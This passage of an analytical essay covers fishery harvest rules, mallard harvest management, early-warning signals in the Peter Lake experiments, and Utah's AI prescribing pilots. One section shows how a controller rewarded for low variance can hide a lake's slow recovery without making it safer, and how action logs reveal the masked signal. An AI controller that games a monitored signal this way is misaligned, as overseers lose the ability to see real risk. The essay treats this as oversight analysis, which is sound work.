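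Each rule was scored on three goals: a large total catch, a steady catch, and a large catch of trophy fish, meaning those older than ten years. The steady-catch score raised each year's catch to the power 0.6, so one huge harvest counted for less than the same amount spread over several years. The table shows average scores over 500 simulated runs of 1,000 years each. Scores are comparable only within a column.

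| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Tuned precautionary rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For the first two goals, tuning a simple three-number rule to the fishery helped more than replacing it with a neural network, which did no better than the tuned rule. The tuned rule's total catch was 11% higher than the default's, and that lead is real, at least in this simulator. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues treat the total catches as essentially equal because a single run typically varies by about 25 points, but an average of 500 runs has a standard error of only about 1 point.

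For trophy fish, the network that also received average weight as an input did about 30% better than any other rule. When a very large generation enters the lake, the average weight falls. The network then halted fishing until those fish were roughly 8 to 15 years old, and then allowed a short burst of fishing that took up to about 75% of the stock. The other rules couldn't do this because total weight doesn't distinguish many small fish from a few large ones.

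The extra measurement probably explains more of this gain than the neural network does, since the network scored only 93 without it. A simple rule that waits for average weight to rise might have achieved much of the same gain, but the researchers didn't test one. Their search also missed the best version of the precautionary rule for trophy fish. That rule becomes a fixed share when both thresholds are near zero, so a perfect search would have scored at least 96 instead of 89.

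The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same model of walleye growth, with one set of biological parameters. A management strategy evaluation would also test them on stocks that grow or reproduce differently. This is especially important for the trophy policy, because a mistake in a year when anglers take 75% of the fish would be very hard to correct.

### Four models of the mallard

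Scientists also disagree about how hunting affects ducks. Adaptive Harvest Management uses the yearly results of hunting seasons to reduce that disagreement. The programme began with mallards, which make up a large part of the US duck harvest. Every spring, survey crews count breeding mallards and the ponds where many of them nest. The US Fish and Wildlife Service then chooses among a few packages of hunting rules for each flyway, or migration route. Its report for the 2025 season, *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), lists the packages for the Mississippi Flyway.

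| Package | Season (days) | Ducks per hunter per day | Of which mallards | Expected harvest of adult male mallards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 | 3 | 2 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 | 6 | 4 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 | 6 | 4 | 11.1% |

(The harvest isn't zero in a closed season because Canadians would still hunt some of the same birds. The liberal package also allows two female mallards a day instead of one.)

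The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* report for the 2012 season describes the four competing models, one for each combination of answers to two disputed questions. The first question is whether hunting deaths are additive, meaning they add to natural deaths, or compensatory, meaning fewer ducks die of other causes when hunters shoot some. The second is whether ducks raise slightly fewer young or far fewer when the population is large.

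For each combination of mallard and pond numbers, an optimisation method, stochastic dynamic programming, finds the package of hunting rules that should produce the largest total harvest over the long term. This requires keeping enough ducks alive to breed. The original procedure weighted each model by how well it had predicted earlier counts.

A small change in the mallard count can change which rules the resulting table prescribes. With five million ponds and a liberal season the year before, the 2025 table prescribes liberal rules at 5.25 million mallards, moderate rules at 5 million, restrictive rules at 4.75 million and a closed season at 4 million. The standard error of the 2024 count was 0.25 million, so an ordinary counting error could shift the decision from one set of rules to the next.

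### Updating belief in each model

Before each spring count, every model forecasts the result. The Service then shifts weight towards the models whose forecasts were closest. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, a model's new weight is proportional to

old weight × e^(−(count − forecast)² / (2 × SE²)),

where SE is the standard error. Suppose two models start with equal weights of 0.5. Model A forecasts 8 million ducks and model B forecasts 10 million. The crews count 9.5 million, with a standard error of 1 million.

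- Model A: 0.5 × e^(−1.5²/2) = 0.162
- Model B: 0.5 × e^(−0.5²/2) = 0.441

Dividing each number by their sum, 0.604, gives new weights of about 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. If the forecasts and count were the same in each of the next two years, B's weight would reach 0.95.

Learning is much slower when the models make similar forecasts. If two forecasts differ by d, each count raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct model by d²/(2 × SE²) on average. Getting from even odds to 95% confidence takes one or two years if the forecasts differ by 2 million ducks, but about 150 years if they differ by 0.2 million.

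The real weights changed slowly. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2005) gave additive mortality a weight of 58%, only slightly more than an even split. A year later the figure was still 58%, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2006) called "equivocal".

In 2022 the Service switched to a single model that uses spring counts, the ages of shot ducks and leg bands reported by hunters to estimate how additive hunting deaths are. In a rough calculation from the 2024 estimates, the effect of hunting falls between the two original hypotheses, which may explain why neither had prevailed. Under liberal rules, hunters kill about 14% of adult males, including birds they shoot but don't retrieve. In the model, this lowers the males' yearly survival from 76% to 69%. Survival would fall to 66% if hunting deaths were fully additive and stay at 76% if they were fully compensatory.

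### Decades of liberal seasons

The estimated number of mid-continent mallards, the population used to set hunting rules for the Mississippi and Central Flyways, fell from 11.9 million in 2016 to 6.2 million in 2023, then rose slightly to 6.6 million in 2024. Krebs (2026), in *Mallard Numbers Continue to Decline, According to Latest USFWS Survey*, reports that the 2026 survey found 11% fewer mallards than the year before. HuntingLife puts the new count at 5.9 million, 26% below the long-term average, though this figure covers a slightly different area from the mid-continent estimates.

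The latest annual report on Adaptive Harvest Management still supports liberal rules in all four flyways for the 2027–28 season, according to HuntingLife. The 2025 decision table prescribed liberal rules at 6 million mallards or more, even with very few ponds, so this result is not very surprising. But a change may be close, as *Another liberal duck season for 2027?* (Drieslein, 2026) quotes an interviewee who said a moderate season was "a couple of steps away".

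Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* reports that scientists blame drought and lost habitat for the decline far more than hunting. This is plausible, since survey pilots found mostly parched land and dry wetlands in 2025 (Outdoor News, 2025). But the mid-continent flyways have had liberal seasons since at least 1998, so Adaptive Harvest Management has had decades of feedback on only one of its possible actions, and the recent record can't show how the ducks would have fared under stricter rules. The Service noted in its 2024 report an "absence of experience (so far)" with the restrictive and moderate packages. The expected harvest rates for those packages rely on older estimates, which the Service rescaled to match what happened in liberal seasons.

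A small change in the rules is hard to evaluate without a comparison. In 2002 the Service allowed liberal and moderate seasons to open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It expected the harvest rate of mid-continent mallards to rise by about 15%. The latest estimate is 4%, with enough uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. The Service cautions that a reliable answer would require controls and random assignment. One option is to choose at random between two packages in years when the decision table rates them almost equally, though hunters might object to losing 15 days to an experiment.

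The Service now also waits longer for each result. It used to choose the rules after the spring count, but now chooses them in the autumn of the year before the season. So the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) informs the 2027–28 rules, whose effect on the ducks won't show until the spring count of 2028, about 18 months after the decision. When the Service makes that choice, it doesn't yet know the effect of the 2026–27 season, so the software calculates a separate decision table for each package that might already be in force. In simulations, the extra delay made little difference to the results.

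The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) announced an end to annual federal rulemaking for hunting seasons. It will instead issue a memorandum every three years, which reduces the paperwork, but it will still decide harvest levels every year.

The COVID-19 pandemic prevented the yearly surveys in 2020 and 2021, so the Service filled the gap with model predictions. The predictions' standard errors were more than twice those of the counts before and after. A prediction can replace a count in the decision table, but it gives no independent evidence about whether the model that produced it is right.

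### When all the models are wrong together

The main objection to both methods is that every candidate model may share the same mistake. Model weights always add up to one, so a poor model can gain weight because the others are worse. In the earlier example, suppose the crews had counted 6 million ducks instead of 9.5 million. Model A would have a weight of 0.998, even though the count was two standard errors below its forecast. Similarly, a catch rule can succeed on every simulated stock and still fail on a real stock that resembles none of them.

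The original mallard models shared a mistake. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* report for the 2002 season describes a correction for predicted population growth that had been 11% too high, an error about as large as the share of adult males that hunters take in a liberal season. In *A Revised Protocol for the Adaptive Harvest Management of Mid-continent Mallards*, Runge, Johnson and colleagues (2002) trace a bias to the balance equation, which combines survival and reproduction to predict the next count. All the models used this equation, so shifting weight from one model to another could not have removed the bias.

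Defenders can reply that people found and corrected this bias by comparing forecasts with counts. The Service also widened the error used in updating the weights, so that one surprising count would change them less. But if forecasts typically miss by 15%, such comparisons take about 15 years to detect an 11% bias with 80% power, by the formula from the watering example. Scientists can shorten the wait by comparing older counts with what the models would have predicted for those years.

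The single model that replaced the four can adjust its estimates every year, which also helps, but it may adjust slowly because it uses data going back to 1974. If prairie wetlands are disappearing permanently, the data from decades of wetter years could make its forecasts too optimistic. The programme's working group lists solutions that allow for changing habitat and climate among its long-term priorities. Its highest priority is a broader reconsideration of North American duck management.

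Another reply is that feedback protects animals even when the models are wrong, because the decision table shortens the season if the mallard count falls far enough, whatever the cause. This protection has limits. Suppose the made-up fish stock has a real growth rate of 5%, below all three simulated versions, and stands at 300,000 tonnes. The fleet takes 7% of the fish each year, but at this size the stock grows by only 3.5%. The catch shrinks along with the stock but always exceeds the growth, so the stock keeps declining towards zero.

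Exceptional-circumstances provisions should eventually catch this, because the slow-growing version predicts a steady stock of 300,000 tonnes. If survey readings have a typical error of 20%, the lower end of their expected range is about a third below that. The real stock takes about 12 years to fall that far, but an unusually low reading would probably trigger a review by the seventh year, when about a fifth of the fish would already be gone. Catching the decline sooner would require a signal that changes before the decline is obvious. Ecologists have looked for such signals in experiments on whole lakes.

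## Lake experiments that tested early-warning signals

Some ecosystems change little for years and then shift quickly to a different state. A clear lake can turn green with algae within weeks, and it may stay green after the pollution stops. Ecologists call the point where the old state stops being stable a tipping point. An overseer who waits for the shift may act too late, so researchers have looked for early-warning signals. These are changes in how a system fluctuates that appear before its average changes much. Two small lakes in Michigan provided some of the best tests.

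### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

The made-up fish stock from the catch-limit example shows the mechanism if the fleet takes a fixed quota instead of a fixed share. With medium growth, a stock of N million tonnes grows by 0.2 × N × (1 − N) million tonnes a year, and the stock holds steady when this growth equals the quota.

| Yearly quota (tonnes) | Steady stock (tonnes) | Extra yearly growth after a loss of 10,000 tonnes | Time to make up half of a small loss |
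|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 800,000 | about 1,200 tonnes | 6 years |
| 48,000 | 600,000 | about 400 tonnes | 17 years |
| 49,500 | 550,000 | about 200 tonnes | 35 years |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | none | never |

After a small loss, the remaining fish have more food and space, so growth exceeds the quota and the stock recovers. This extra growth shrinks as the stock falls towards 500,000 tonnes, the size at which it grows fastest. With any quota above 50,000 tonnes, the catch exceeds growth at every stock size and the fish disappear. At a quota of 48,000 tonnes, the stock is still 60% of its unfished size, which looks healthy, but it takes three times as long to recover as it does at a quota of 32,000 tonnes.

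This is called critical slowing down. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the general rule that the return time is 1/|λ|, where λ is the rate at which a small disturbance shrinks. λ reaches zero at the tipping point. In the table, it rises from −0.12 a year at the lowest quota to −0.04 a year at 48,000 tonnes.

### What slow recovery does to the measurements

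Overseers can rarely disturb a lake on purpose and time its recovery, but the weather disturbs it every day. The simplest description of the result is a first-order autoregressive model:

x_t₊₁ = φ x_t + ε_t,

where x_t is how far the lake is from its normal state on day t, φ is the share of that deviation left a day later, and ε_t is a new random shock with variance σ². If φ is 0.5, only 3% of a shock remains after five days. If φ is 0.9, 59% remains.

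Each day then resembles the day before more closely. The correlation between neighbouring readings, called lag-1 autocorrelation, equals φ in this model. The variance rises too, because new shocks arrive before old ones have faded. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance V satisfies V = φ²V + σ², so

V = σ² / (1 − φ²).

With φ at 0.5 the variance is 1.3 times σ², and with φ at 0.9 it is 5.3 times σ².

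With 28 daily readings, the standard error of the estimate of φ is about √((1 − φ²)/28), or 0.16 when the true value is 0.5. Four weeks of data can therefore distinguish 0.5 from 0.9, but not reliably 0.5 from 0.7. A longer window would give a more precise estimate but would show a change later, because it would still include readings from when the lake was healthy.

### Adding predators to Peter Lake

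Peter Lake covers 2.7 hectares. It and neighbouring Paul Lake were two basins of a single hourglass-shaped lake until researchers separated them with an earthen dike (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019, *Time scale of resilience loss*). The two lakes get the same weather, so Paul Lake can serve as a comparison, which many of the greenhouse and field trials lacked.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues report changing Peter Lake's food web by adding largemouth bass. At first, small fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult bass. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young ones. As these grew, they ate or scared off the small fish, which had been eating zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. By mid-August 2010, Peter Lake resembled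 Paul Lake in its small fish, zooplankton and algae.

Every five minutes, floating sensors measured chlorophyll, a pigment that indicates the amount of algae. The team calculated variance, autocorrelation and other indicators over the preceding 28 days. In July 2009, autocorrelation in Peter Lake was close to one and the rate of recovery from small disturbances was close to zero. Variance was high for most of that year. Paul Lake showed no such pattern. The signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

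A warning that comes a year before a shift ends may come much less than a year before the shift becomes unstoppable. In July 2009 the extra bass were already in the lake and breeding, and Carpenter and colleagues didn't test whether removing them would have stopped the shift. They also call the conditions ideal for detection. They changed the lake slowly, measured it constantly, had a matching lake next door, and knew a shift was coming.

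### Stopping the nutrients when the signals appeared

In the next experiment, described in *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), a team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia added nutrients to Peter Lake in 2015 to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, which are algae-like bacteria that can be toxic. Paul Lake got no nutrients, and a third lake got them continuously. This time, the researchers set boundaries for the indicators in advance and agreed to stop adding nutrients to Peter Lake if the indicators crossed them.

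On 1 June, the researchers began adding 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day to Peter Lake, plus nitrogen. That is only about 81 grams of phosphorus a day for the whole lake. They stopped on 29 June, after the alarm came, having added roughly 2.3 kilograms of phosphorus. Algal pigments, oxygen saturation and acidity in Peter Lake then quickly became similar to those in Paul Lake, while the third lake had a large bloom. Pace told Samarrai (2017), in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, that the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

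This experiment tested the whole sequence of measurement, alarm, action and result, which few of the other cases have done. That matters because a correct forecast can be useless if it arrives too late or if nobody can act on it. The researchers also set the boundaries in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient alarm afterwards. The tuna commissions' exceptional-circumstances provisions have a similar purpose but leave more to judgement.

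The evidence that the halt prevented a bloom is good but not conclusive, because only one lake received the treatment and enrichment doesn't always cause a bloom. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) describes six whole-lake nutrient additions, five of which led to blooms. *Measuring Resilience and Stability with Dissolved Oxygen and pH Data* (Pace, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) also reports additions that produced none. Batt and colleagues report that, on the automatic sensors, Peter Lake's chlorophyll peaked in mid-June and was already low when the researchers stopped adding nutrients. Cyanobacteria may still have been increasing within that total, but some of the decline probably had a cause other than the halt.

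Interpreting the warning signal required a comparison with Paul Lake. Paul Lake's own autocorrelation peaked around 19 June, although nobody had added anything to it, so someone watching only that lake might have raised a false alarm. Batt and colleagues found that the difference between the two lakes rose sharply at about the same time whether they used readings every five minutes or two-day averages. An overseer therefore needs a comparable system that the controller isn't changing, but doesn't have to find exactly the right sampling interval.

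### Why ordinary lake records are less encouraging

Carl Boettiger, whose group trained the walleye controllers, and Alan Hastings argued in 2012 that much of the historical evidence for early-warning signals suffers from selection bias, because researchers often look for signals in records of systems they already know collapsed. A stable population can collapse through bad luck, usually after several bad years in a row. Those years make consecutive values more similar and spread them further from the average, so autocorrelation and variance rise even though no tipping point is near. Many records chosen because they end in collapse will therefore contain "warnings". Gsell (2016) tested four indicators on five freshwater ecosystems with well-understood transitions. This kind of sample can show which shifts the indicators missed, but measuring false alarms also requires lakes that stayed stable.

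Boettiger and Hastings also showed that detection can be weak even without this bias. They simulated a system approaching a tipping point and a stable one, and short records from the two were often too similar to tell apart.

The Peter Lake experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers chose the lake before anything happened to it. Ordinary monitoring records don't have this advantage. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the indicators on plankton records of this kind from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel. They first checked whether each lake's total plant plankton and total animal plankton had passed through a real tipping point, and found that only 4 of the 18 cases had. Several other lakes had changed abruptly, but in ways that, in theory, shouldn't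 produce slowing.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the indicators on 44 records that led up to a tipping point and 242 that didn't. The best group of methods combined several species and classified 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly records correctly. Both uncertainty ranges included 50%, the score expected from guessing. The most common method, which follows one species through a moving window, classified only 29% of yearly records correctly. These results somewhat overstate the indicators' accuracy, because the researchers chose the data preparation that worked best on lakes with a tipping point.

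I think these results and the Peter Lake results are compatible. In 2009 the strongest autocorrelation in Peter Lake lasted about five weeks. That would cover only one or two points in a monthly record and wouldn't show up in a yearly one. O'Brien and colleagues also applied the indicators to every kind of plankton, though only some kinds may slow down. Their study is strong evidence that a generic alarm won't work with ordinary records, but weaker evidence against using sensors that take readings every five minutes in a well-understood lake.

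### Shifts that give no warning

Critical slowing down precedes a shift only if conditions gradually weaken the old state. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe three other routes.

A single large shock can make a healthy system collapse. With a quota of 32,000 tonnes, the made-up stock is steady at 800,000 tonnes and recovers fairly quickly from small losses. But below 200,000 tonnes it grows by less than the quota. A disease that killed four-fifths of the fish would leave 160,000 tonnes and start a collapse, and the earlier survey data would contain no sign of it.

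Ordinary fluctuations can tip a system if several bad years happen to come in a row. Rapid change can also tip a system that would have survived the same change if it had come slowly. Even when conditions do cross a tipping point, crossing it quickly leaves less time for the warning signals to build up. In the simulations in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, the speed of the change affected how easy most of the signals were to detect.

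Sometimes recovery slows before a collapse but the measurements don't show it. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that fairly simple population models could collapse without the usual warning signals. Near a tipping point, the population recovers slowly from only one particular combination of changes, such as more juveniles together with fewer adults. If random shocks rarely produce that combination, or if the survey counts something that it barely affects, the variance hardly rises.

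The signals can also rise without any tipping point. More variable weather or a new sensor with a larger error increases the variance measured in a stable lake. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems without tipping points that always show warning signals. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that in some models variance and autocorrelation fall before the shift, so an alarm that responds only to increases would miss it.

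### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a detector monitors 1,000 lakes, 5% of which will shift this year. It catches 80% of the approaching shifts and gives a false alarm for 10% of the stable lakes.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakes that will shift | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Lakes that won't | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All lakes | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (about 30%) are correct. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 1.2% of the lakes without one go on to shift.

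The same detector would look far better in an experiment where most of the lakes bloom. If five out of six enriched lakes bloom, as in the additions that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, about 98% of its alarms would be correct. An agency therefore can't assume that an alarm in an ordinary lake is as reliable as one in Peter Lake.

A 30% chance of a shift justifies stopping the nutrients if doing so would prevent the damage and cost less than 30% of it. Pausing a fertiliser programme for a month might pass this test, while closing a fishery for a decade might not. People may also stop responding after false alarms. If a stable lake has a 10% chance of a false alarm each year, it has a 65% chance of at least one within ten years.

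Requiring two indicators to agree would make alarms much more reliable if their errors were independent. With two such detectors, about 77% of joint alarms would be correct, although the pair would catch only 64% of shifts. But variance and autocorrelation calculated from the same chlorophyll readings tend to be wrong at the same time, so the real gain would be smaller. Accepting an alarm from any one of several indicators catches more shifts but also produces more false alarms. Wilkinson and colleagues found that at least one indicator gave a warning before the peak in all but one case. That is encouraging, but the standard is easy to meet, because with five independent indicators and a 10% false-alarm rate for each, 41% of stable lakes would also set off at least one.

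Measurements from different parts of a lake might provide more independent evidence, but the results so far conflict. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues mapped an enriched lake and found that spatial variance and correlation changed before a bloom (*Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, 2017). Buelo, Pace and colleagues found that spatial signals gave little or no warning (*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, 2022).

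### Detectors trained on simulated tipping points

Machine learning might find patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss, but it needs many examples, and well-documented real shifts are rare. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on simulated data from many randomly generated mathematical models, some of which approached a tipping point. They reasoned that very different systems behave alike close to a tipping point, so a network could learn the common pattern from simulations and recognise it elsewhere. In their tests on other models and some real records, including ancient climate shifts, the network generally did better than the standard indicators.

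O'Brien and colleagues were sceptical of such tests because developers had mostly used simulations and a few "cherry-picked" real transitions. They tried another network, EWSNet, on their nine lakes. It had two versions, one trained on scaled data and the other on unscaled data. The last column of the table below applies the 5% base rate from the earlier example.

| Version and record | Tipping points flagged | Other records wrongly flagged | Alarms correct at a 5% base rate |
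|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, monthly | 92% | 80% | 6% |
| Unscaled, yearly | 88% | 94% | 5% |
| Scaled, monthly | 12% | 23% | 3% |
| Scaled, yearly | 8% | 3% | 12% |

The unscaled version caught nearly every tipping point, as the first column of percentages shows, but only because it raised an alarm for nearly every record. An alarm therefore gave an overseer almost no information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this version could still suit someone for whom a missed shift is much worse than an unnecessary intervention. But by these figures, intervening in every lake would add few unnecessary interventions and miss no shifts.

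The comparison put EWSNet at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend further training on data that resemble the target system, but O'Brien and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted to test the network as a general tool and lacked suitable training data for each lake. Generating such data requires a good model of the lake, and they ask whether someone with that model would still need the network. Fertiliser controllers trained with domain randomisation also depend on a realistic simulator.

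Prospective validation, which means testing a detector on shifts that haven't happened yet, was still a critical challenge in 2026, according to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes. They describe the leading detectors as networks trained on simulated tipping scenarios. A convincing test would involve running a fixed detector on live data from many lakes for several years and publishing every alarm, including those not followed by a shift.

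### Whether a warning leaves time to act

Peter Lake's managers could stop the cause of the bloom on the day of the alarm, but most managers can't, because nutrients reach an ordinary lake from farms, sewage and its own sediment, and cutting them can take years. Pace told Samarrai that a warning system can help if people can rapidly reduce nutrients or treat the algae, but that reducing nutrient inputs from the start would be better.

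Contamin and Ellison (2009) asked how much advance warning six indicators give, and whether a system's inertia, which can help or hurt, lets managers stop a shift in that time. Batt and colleagues simulated phosphorus in a lake and its sediment. In their model, a clear lake turns murky when phosphorus inputs exceed about 1.00 gram per square metre per year, but it doesn't clear again until inputs fall below about 0.52. A small cut is therefore enough just before the tipping point, but after the shift a manager has to cut inputs by nearly half.

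Batt and colleagues raised the inputs steadily over 200 simulated years. The inputs crossed the tipping point around year 170, and the phosphorus in the water still hadn't jumped by year 200. This delay gives managers decades to reverse course, but it also means the water can look acceptable long after the inputs have become too high for it to stay that way.

Fast systems leave less time to act. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* reports that abundance became more variable about one generation before the populations collapsed, which may be too late to intervene. Changes in behaviour appeared about twice as early. If the animals are easy to watch, a biologist who knows the species may therefore get an earlier warning than someone who has only population counts.

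It is hard to collect enough data on a fish stock. Suppose the quota on the made-up stock rises by 1,000 tonnes a year for 16 years, from 32,000 to 48,000. The autocorrelation between yearly counts rises only from about 0.89 to 0.96, while an estimate from 16 counts has a standard error of about 0.1. Even with perfect surveys, nobody could reliably detect its recovery slowing until the stock was close to collapse. The method worked in Peter Lake partly because algae reproduce within hours or days, so four weeks of readings covered many generations. Cod and trees recover so slowly that four weeks of readings would show almost nothing about their recovery.

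### A controller rewarded for keeping the signal quiet

If developers reward a controller for low variance and low autocorrelation, it can earn the reward without making the lake any safer. Suppose a controller can treat the water to raise or lower the amount of algae. The lake is close to its tipping point, with φ at 0.9. Each day the controller cancels part of the deviation it measures, using the action u_t = −0.4 x_t. The lake then follows

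x_t₊₁ = 0.9 x_t − 0.4 x_t + ε_t = 0.5 x_t + ε_t.

The autocorrelation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the variance from 5.3 to 1.3 times σ², the same values as in a lake that recovers quickly by itself. But nutrients can keep building up, and if the treatment stops, φ immediately returns to 0.9. Even at the tipping point, where φ is 1, the treated lake would have an autocorrelation of only 0.6. Two lakes with the same low autocorrelation and variance could therefore face very different risks, so the signal no longer meets Prentice's criterion for a valid proxy.

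Leaving an early-warning signal out of the reward removes the controller's incentive to hide it, but the controller can still weaken it as a side effect. Any controller that holds algae, soil moisture or a fish stock steady also suppresses the fluctuations that would reveal slow recovery.

A complete log of the controller's actions can recover the hidden signal. The overseer subtracts each day's action from the next reading, which gives

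x_t₊₁ − u_t = 0.9 x_t + ε_t,

and then estimates how strongly the result depends on x_t. The answer is about 0.9, and the lake's slow recovery is visible again. This works only if the log is accurate and the treatment has the effect that the overseer assumes. If a dose of algaecide removes half as much algae as expected, the estimate comes out at 1.1 instead of 0.9.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend measuring recovery directly where possible, for example by causing a small disturbance and timing the return. The overseer would have to pause the controller during the test. The disturbance should be small and the pause short, because a slightly larger push might tip a lake that recovers slowly.

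## AI prescribing in Utah and the staged removal of review

The researchers at Peter Lake agreed in advance which readings would make them stop adding nutrients. Utah has also set conditions in advance, but for doctors to gradually stop checking an AI system's prescriptions. In the state's pilots, review becomes lighter as the number of checked prescriptions grows, but prescriptions can accumulate much faster than evidence of how the patients are doing.

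Utah's legislature created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree with an industry's regulator to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Renewals for chronic conditions

The first prescribing pilot, run by the company Doctronic, became public in January 2026. It covers 190 common drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the software can renew a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new one, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says a physician checks the first 250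 renewals in each drug class before the software may prescribe alone, and about 10% at random after that.

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot. A day later, the Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. After about three months, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures to later phases.

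Early data in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides show that clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This is a good sign, but agreement can't reveal a problem that is missing from the information they all see. An article in Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Unlike a pharmacist, the software can't measure the patient's blood pressure before renewing the prescription. A physician who reviews only the software's records could therefore approve the renewal without knowing that the drug had stopped working. A blood-pressure reading is a simple remedy here, since it takes minutes and is a far better guide than the prescription alone.

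The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on the number of renewals accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Some harm may therefore go unreported, since a patient whose blood pressure rises slowly may never tell the company.

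### Nolla's three stages

Nolla Health's software, which has issued new acne prescriptions since 5 October 2026, goes further because no doctor has chosen the drug beforehand. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
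- Up to the 500th patient, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same stages, with review by one physician in the first and review of a weekly sample in the last. To advance, Nolla needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Its published targets don't include improvement in patients' acne.

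The UK guideline body NICE recommends a 12-week course of first-line acne treatment, followed by a review, and warns that improvement may not be noticeable for six to eight weeks. At 50 new patients a week, Nolla would reach its 100th patient in two weeks and its 500th in ten. If patient counts alone determined when full review ended, it would end before any patient had finished the course.

The minimum durations improve on this only slightly. Suppose Nolla enrols 25 patients a week for the first four weeks and 50 a week after that.

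| End of week | Earliest change in review | Patients treated | Treated for at least 8 weeks | Treated for at least 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Approval in advance ends | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | Review of every case ends | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| 16 | | 700 | 300 | 100 |
| 24 | | 1,100 | 700 | 500 |

When sampling begins, the first of the 500 patients are only just finishing their course, and the rest are still partway through. The state could look at eight-week results from 100 of them, which would be a useful proxy. Sampling can't start before 28 December 2026. Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published patient numbers, so the actual pace is unknown.

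The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla's parent company (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) runs for 12 months. It refers to mandatory reporting, statistical validation and outside auditors, and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. But unless the state extends the agreement, it will end before patients who start in the last 12 weeks finish their course.

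### What a reviewer can catch on the first day

A physician who reads a prescription before it is sent can catch the wrong drug, an allergy, a retinoid (a drug related to vitamin A) for a pregnant patient, or a rash that isn't acne. Skin irritation usually appears within the first few weeks, in time for the later reviews. Treatment failure takes about 12 weeks to establish, and scars from undertreated acne can take longer to appear.

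Early review can also prevent some slow harms if their cause is already known. Using an antibiotic cream alone for months encourages resistant bacteria, so NICE advises against it. A reviewer can see on the first day that a prescription contains only an antibiotic, before any resistance can be seen.

Faults that the software and the reviewer share are harder to catch. Suppose the scan makes acne look milder on dark skin, where redness is harder to see. The software would choose too weak a treatment, and a physician looking at the same images might well agree. The fault would show only when patients with dark skin improved less than others, and only if someone collected and compared the results.

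The safety targets are also weaker than they sound. If no serious harm occurs among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. This limit holds only if every harm has had time to appear and someone has reported it.

The agreement target has a similar problem with small samples. If the state judged the software on its first 100 prescriptions, software with a true agreement rate of 93% would pass 29% of the time. Software with a true rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports from earlier cases, would fail 21% of the time.

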